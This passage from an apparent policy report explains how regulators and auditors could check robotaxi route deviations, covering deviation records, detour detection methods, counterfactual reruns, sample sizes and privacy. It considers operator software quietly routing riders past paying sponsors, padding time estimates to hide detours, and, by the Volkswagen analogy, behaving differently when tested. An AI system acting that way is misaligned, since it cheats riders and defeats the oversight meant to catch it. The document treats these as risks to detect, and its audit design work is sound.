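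The critics are still right that stopping, though easy to reverse for one car, can be harmful when a whole fleet does it, as happened when San Francisco's traffic lights went out and Waymos blocked the streets. Remote staff can't help if hundreds of cars call at once. For routes and stops, an operator therefore needs separate plans for large failures, because a table of individual trips can't cover them. The objection is much weaker for changes of destination, which should be rare enough for a person to handle. A rider who waits a few minutes for that person is usually better off than one taken to the wrong place.

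## How could anyone check whether a deviation was justified?

A rule about deviations only helps if someone can check afterwards whether the agent followed it. A rider can see the car turn off the usual road but not why, and the company's staff may not know either. Tech Brew (2023) reported that Aman Nalavade, a product manager at Waymo, couldn't pinpoint why a car would make four left turns instead of a right. Nalavade said that routes depend on criteria including traffic and the side of the road where the rider wants to get out. A product manager can't be expected to know the reason for every turn, so the software has to record its reasons if anyone is to check them later.

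### What a record must hold

An operator should keep a *deviation record* that lets someone who wasn't in the car reconstruct each decision. The middle column below gives an example from the version of the pharmacy trip in which the rider insists on going to the closed shop and the car detects the flood on the way.

| Entry | On the pharmacy trip | What it helps an investigator check |
|---|---|---|
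| The request as given | The pharmacy's name and map pin, entered at 21:40 | Whether the rider or the system chose the destination |
| The route and arrival time shown | The usual road, arriving at 22:00 | What the rider expected |
| Each change, with its time and stated reason | 21:48: bridge road, water ahead | Whether the rules allow that reason |
| What the system knew | Camera images of the water, closure notices, predicted times for each road | Whether the evidence supported the reason |
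| Who or what triggered the change | Route-planning software, with its version number | Whether that person or system had the authority |
| Any payment involved | The rival pharmacy pays $5 a visit; nobody pays for the bridge road | Whether money could have influenced the choice |
| What the requester was told | 21:48: new road, the reason, arrival at 22:04 | Whether the explanation was true and came in time |
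| How they answered | Tapped "OK" at 21:49 | Whether they agreed, objected or stayed silent |

The software has to save the reason when it changes the destination, because people who explain a trip afterwards may be guessing. Sam Schwartz, for example, got two different explanations for the stop short of his hotel. A reason saved at the time would have shown which one the system acted on.

The payment entry also needs to include arrangements that aren't tied to a single trip. If a shop pays the operator a monthly fee, a record of payments for this visit alone would be accurate but would leave out the fee.

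Every trip needs at least a short record of the request, the route shown and the place where the vehicle stopped. If an operator kept records only for trips it considered deviations, it would be choosing which trips anyone could check.

An operator could still edit a record after a complaint. To guard against this, its system could send a regulator a *hash* of each record every night. A hash is a short string computed from the record, and it changes if anyone alters the record. The regulator would learn nothing about the trips but could later confirm that a record was the original. A hash doesn't help if the record was false from the start, so investigators also need other evidence. For example, if three of the operator's other cars drove down the "flooded" road in the same ten minutes without slowing, there was probably no flood.

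### The best route at the time

An investigator judges a route by comparing it with the reference route, which must be based on what was known when the route was chosen. Suppose the usual road takes 20 minutes and the bridge road takes 24. The car takes the bridge road because of a report of flooding on the usual road, but the report turns out to be false. If the investigator uses hindsight, the reference route is the usual road and the detour ratio is 24/20, or 1.2. Given the information available at the time, the bridge road was the best route, so it is the reference route and the ratio is 1.

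A bad decision can also look justified in hindsight. If a car takes a longer road to pass a sponsor's business and a crash then closes the shorter one, the detour looks justified, although nobody could have foreseen the crash.

"What was known" should include published closure notices, whether or not the operator read them, because otherwise an operator could improve its results by not checking for notices.

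An operator that computes its own reference route can hide detours in its time estimates. Suppose one road takes 20 minutes and another, which passes a sponsor, takes 24. The operator's software adds four minutes to the estimate for the first road because cars sometimes need help from staff at a junction there. Both roads are now predicted to take 24 minutes, so the car can pass the sponsor and still have a detour ratio of 1, meaning no detour. The extra four minutes may be a fair estimate, but the rider has no way to tell.

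An auditor would do better to compute the reference route from independent map and traffic data. Ordinary maps include roads that a robotaxi can't use, but California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to give local authorities a list of all the public roads where their vehicles will operate. The auditor can check for a detour by comparing the car's route with the best route on the listed roads. If the best route on all roads is faster still, the difference is the time the rider lost by choosing a robotaxi. The rider should know about that delay at booking, but it isn't a detour.

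### Looking for unusual routes

Researchers have developed software that searches GPS records for dishonest taxi routes. *FastATDC* (2022) traces several of these methods, starting with one called TRAOD, which splits each route into pieces and looks for odd ones. A later method, iBAT, compares a trip with others between the same two places. *Coupled IGMM-GANs for deep multimodal anomaly detection in human mobility data* (2018) explains that iBAT scores the whole trip by how many squares of a map grid it shares with the others. Its successor, iBOAT, can work while the trip is still under way and picks out the unusual part. It goes roughly as follows:

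1. Divide the map into a grid and write each trip as a list of squares.
2. Collect past trips with the same origin and destination.
3. Keep the new trip's most recent squares in a "window", and find the share of past trips that passed through the same squares in the same order.
4. If the share is high enough, add the next square to the window. If it is too low, mark the latest square as anomalous and start a new window there.

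Suppose there are 200 past trips from the rider's street to the pharmacy, and the cut-off is 5%. For the first few squares, 180 of the 200 match, so the window grows. Then the car turns towards the bridge, where only three past trips (1.5%) went, so the method marks the square and starts again. It keeps marking squares until the car rejoins the usual road. The marked squares show where the trip was unusual.

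The iBOAT paper reports an AUC of at least 0.99 on taxi data, which means that a randomly chosen anomalous trip has at least a 99% chance of getting a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. This measures how well the method recognises unusual routes, but an unusual route can be justified, as the bridge road was. *MSD-Kmeans* (2019) also notes that traffic and the layout of the roads can lengthen a taxi trip without any fraud.

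The method also shares a weakness with the usual-route test in sea law, because an operator that sends every car past a sponsor makes that road look normal. An auditor also has to group trips by their stated destination rather than by where they ended. Otherwise, a car that took its rider to the rival pharmacy would match other trips to the rival, and the audit would miss the deviation.

Newer detectors use neural networks, and *IBAD* (2026) describes several. GM-VSAE learns a compressed description of the routes taxis usually take. GETAD adds the road network's layout and past use, which should help it distinguish a rare but sensible road from a pointless loop. FOTraj adds a language model and is designed for noisy real-time data. None of them can detect from the route alone whether someone paid for it.

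These scores are probably most useful for choosing which trips to examine closely. An auditor could take the 500 trips with the highest scores and read their deviation records. Operators can do this too. *How to Eliminate Detour Behaviors in E-hailing?* (2019) describes research done during an internship in the map department of DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company. A robotaxi operator would have less reason to publish what it found, though, because it would be looking for detours by its own software, while DiDi was looking for detours by its drivers.

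### Comparing paired trips

An auditor can also compare two trips that faced the same conditions, as the New York taxi study did on a large scale. In 2024, two San Francisco Chronicle reporters compared Waymo with human-driven Ubers on a smaller scale. According to The Driverless Digest's *Waymo is coming*, the Waymos took different routes and drove more slowly, which made their trips longer.

The newsletter's author wasn't surprised, since Waymo didn't yet use freeways and followed traffic law more closely than Uber drivers did. The extra time therefore came from slower driving, a smaller choice of roads and any detours. To separate these causes, an audit has to measure distance as well as time, and compare each car's route with the best one on the roads it is allowed to use.

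An audit that measures only the time until the car parks leaves out the walk to the destination. The same author described getting out of a Waymo at a red light rather than letting it loop around the block, make a U-turn and stop three minutes' walk from the venue.

Futurism's *Time and Money* describes a Forbes comparison of 50 rides in Los Angeles, which found that Waymo took twice as long as services like Uber. Forbes compared the price at booking, the quoted wait and the estimated arrival time. These figures help someone choose a ride, but no one can use them to detect a detour that the operator has already built into the estimates.

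A single pair of rides is weak evidence about whether a deviation was justified. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi goes head-to-head with Waymo in race across San Francisco* reports a race in which a Waymo beat a Tesla robotaxi by four minutes. The Tesla diverted around a construction zone, but the Waymo had also picked up its passenger and left before the Tesla arrived. The result doesn't show how much of the gap came from the diversion, or whether the diversion was a mistake.

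The best pairs for testing commercial detours would come from the same fleet. Two testers could order cars at the same time, from the same door to the same address, one with paid suggestions on and the other with them off. Both cars would have the same software and permitted roads, so a consistent difference between their routes would probably come from the paid suggestions. The testers should use ordinary accounts, because an operator that recognised them could give them better routes than other customers get.

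### Running the same request again

Without sending out cars, auditors can run a *counterfactual test*, which shows what the software would have done if one thing had been different. The auditor takes a sample of past requests, with the map, traffic and closure data the system had at the time, and runs each request twice through the same version of the software. One run uses the real settings, and the other sets all payments to zero or switches off a fleet goal, such as ending trips near busy areas. Since everything else stays the same, any difference in the route, drop-off point or suggestions comes from that setting.

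The run with the real settings should first reproduce the original trip. If it doesn't, either the saved data is incomplete or the software makes some choices at random. If the software makes random choices, the auditor needs to run each request many times and compare the averages.

Suppose an auditor reruns 10,000 requests with the payments removed, and the route changes on 300 of them. If the original routes were four minutes longer on average, the payments added 20 hours of travel across those 300 trips. Averaged over all 10,000 trips, the delay is about 7 seconds each, which a comparison of ordinary trips would almost certainly miss.

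A rerun can't show how the rider would have answered a different question, or what traffic the car would have met on a road it didn't take. Switching off a fleet goal for one trip also doesn't show what would have happened with it off for the whole fleet, because the other cars would have been in different places. And a model that has already learned to favour sponsors will do so in both runs.

The auditor also has to trust that the cars run the same software as the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and ran the engines more cleanly during them. Operators will want to run these tests on their own computers to protect their code. The auditor should therefore choose the requests and settings, check the software version against the deviation records, and send testers out in real cars.

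### How many trips an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether trips with a sponsor nearby have a higher average detour ratio than trips without one. Ratios vary a great deal for innocent reasons. If their standard deviation is 15 percentage points, the number of trips needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × 15² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 2² ≈ 880

The 2 in the denominator is the smallest rise the auditor wants to detect, in percentage points, such as a rise in the average ratio from 1.05 to 1.07. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it exists. Detecting a 1-point rise would take four times as many trips, or about 3,500 in each group, while a 5-point rise would take about 140.

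Reruns need far fewer trips because they compare each request with itself. If the differences between the two runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, about 50 requests are enough to detect the same 2-point rise. An auditor should still rerun more requests if payments affect only a few trips, since a sample of 50 could easily miss all of them.

The estimate of 880 trips per group also holds only if trips are independent, and trips on the same evening in the same traffic are not. If an auditor samples 20 trips a day and trips on the same day have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, which brings it to about 1,700 trips per group. Testing many districts separately also produces false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor who tests 100 districts where the agents are honest should expect to flag about five of them.

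Two percentage points is a small effect for any one rider, just 24 seconds on a 20-minute trip. Over a million such trips, it would add up to more than 6,600 hours.

For the same reason, statistics can't settle a single rider's complaint. A rider who takes two trips a week would need more than eight years to take 880 trips, and would still need a comparison group. One very bad trip isn't proof either. If detour ratios followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of an honest agent's trips would be at least 30 points above average.

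An investigator has to judge a complaint by the deviation record. If a rider says that the car went out of its way to pass a shop, the investigator can check the reason the software recorded for the detour, the evidence for that reason and any payment. One trip is enough to uphold the complaint if the record shows that a payment changed the route. If the operator has no record, it should have to refund the rider, since only the operator could have kept one.

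### What regulators collect

As of late 2026, most reporting rules deal with crashes and with vehicles that block traffic. California's DMV requires each driverless vehicle to save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. This data would rarely show why a car left its route ten minutes before the collision, and the requirement doesn't apply to trips without one.

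Manufacturers also send the DMV quarterly reports on miles driven and on *immobilizations*. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an immobilization as a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away. The reports include how long each one lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. This definition excludes Mike Johns's car, which kept moving around a parking lot, and would also exclude a car that parked properly outside the wrong pharmacy.

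The California DMV can send a manufacturer a notice about any incident, including one it learns of from the public, and ask for further information such as the location, the software version and the contributing factors. It can suspend the permit of a manufacturer that doesn't respond. The DMV could use these powers to ask about a changed destination, but only if somebody noticed and reported it and the operator still had the data.

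The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) comes closer to collecting the data an auditor needs. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) replaced quarterly totals with a separate entry for each incident, giving the time, place, vehicle, type of complaint and any payout. The complaint types include pickup and drop-off, accessibility and customer service, so a ride to the wrong place would appear if the rider complained. Operators also report each trip, including unfulfilled ones, so a refusal may appear in the data even without a complaint.

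The location fields in a CPUC table of trip data are less helpful. They give the zip code and census tract of each pickup and drop-off and the miles between them, but not the requested destination, so a trip that ended at the rival pharmacy would look like any other trip there. Before the 2024 decision, operators had to count drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb, but that count would not have included a car that stopped right against the curb outside the wrong building.

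Complaints are a poor substitute for a record of every changed destination, because riders can't complain about a detour they don't know about. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a tabulation of the filings, lists 13 complaints per 100,000 Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025. Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of 3.9 million requests that quarter, so the rate amounts to only about 480 complaints of all kinds.

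CPUC staff can also inspect records that a carrier keeps or has to keep, under a statute quoted in CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September. This power would be much more useful if carriers had to keep a record of deviations.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires reports of crashes. California requires manufacturers to file the same reports with the DMV, and would keep the June 2025 version of the requirements even if the federal government rescinded the order. Neither requirement covers a car that takes its passenger to the wrong side of the city without crashing.

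Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car must record events such as switching the system on, asking the driver to take over and starting an emergency manoeuvre. These records help to establish whether the person or the system was driving. The list of required records doesn't include the destination.

None of these rules appears to require an operator to report a changed destination if the car doesn't crash or block a lane and nobody complains. The CPUC could fix most of this by adding a few columns to its trip reports for the requested drop-off point, its distance from the actual stop, who made the change, and why.

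### Whose trips the auditor sees

The data an auditor needs most, exact addresses and times, also reveals the most about riders. It can show that someone visited a clinic, a mosque or a divorce lawyer. Removing names doesn't solve this, because a daily trip from one house to one office is often enough to identify the rider.

Census tracts and zip codes protect riders' privacy better, but they hide short deviations. The spot where Schwartz's ride stopped could easily be in the same tract as his hotel. Another trip-data table, in the California Code of Regulations, includes the exact latitude and longitude of each pickup and drop-off. Those coordinates would be precise enough to measure Schwartz's walk if the requested destination were also recorded, but they would also put the locations of riders' homes in a government database.

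Operators could avoid much of this conflict by reporting how far from the requested destination each trip ended, instead of reporting the locations. An entry such as "stopped 480 metres short, planned protest" lets a regulator count such stops without learning the name of the hotel. The detour ratio also leaves out the locations. To check that the operator measured these figures honestly, an auditor should be able to see the exact records for a random sample of perhaps 1,000 trips, on the operator's premises and without taking copies.

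Requesters should be able to get the records of their own trips. This is harder when the requester isn't the passenger, because someone who books a ride for a partner could use the record to find out where the partner got out. The operator should therefore ask an adult passenger before sharing the passenger's part of the record, even if the requester paid for the trip.

A privacy advocate could object that a duty to keep records creates data that police could demand and hackers could steal. Operators already hold most of this data, but one that would have deleted it after a month would now have to keep it longer. A short limit on storage would reduce the risk. Ninety days might be enough for most trips, with longer storage only if somebody complains or the destination changed.

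California's privacy rule also affects the choice. For personal information that isn't needed for safe operation, the DMV lets manufacturers either tell passengers what they collect and how they will use it, or anonymize the data. The rule would probably cover a record of who paid for a detour, since a car can drive safely without one. An operator that anonymized this record immediately couldn't match it to a later complaint, so it should tell passengers about the record instead.

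Companies also withhold data for reasons mostly unrelated to their riders. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* shows that Waymo and Cruise claimed confidentiality for parts of their reports, and that the public versions omitted those fields while the commission reviewed the claims. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, a tracker of the filings, notes that redactions can cover whole tables. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* reports that Waymo stopped publicly disclosing its local trip numbers in 2025.

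A citywide total doesn't identify any rider, though it might help a competitor decide where to expand. It also matters for public safety. After the power cut of December 2025, SFMTA and San Francisco's emergency services told the CPUC that the city's own records were not enough for a comprehensive view of how robotaxis had affected the emergency response, and they drew partly on data that Waymo had shared. The DMV requires manufacturers to justify what they redact. A manufacturer would find it hard to justify hiding a count of changed destinations by city and reason, because a competitor would learn very little from it.
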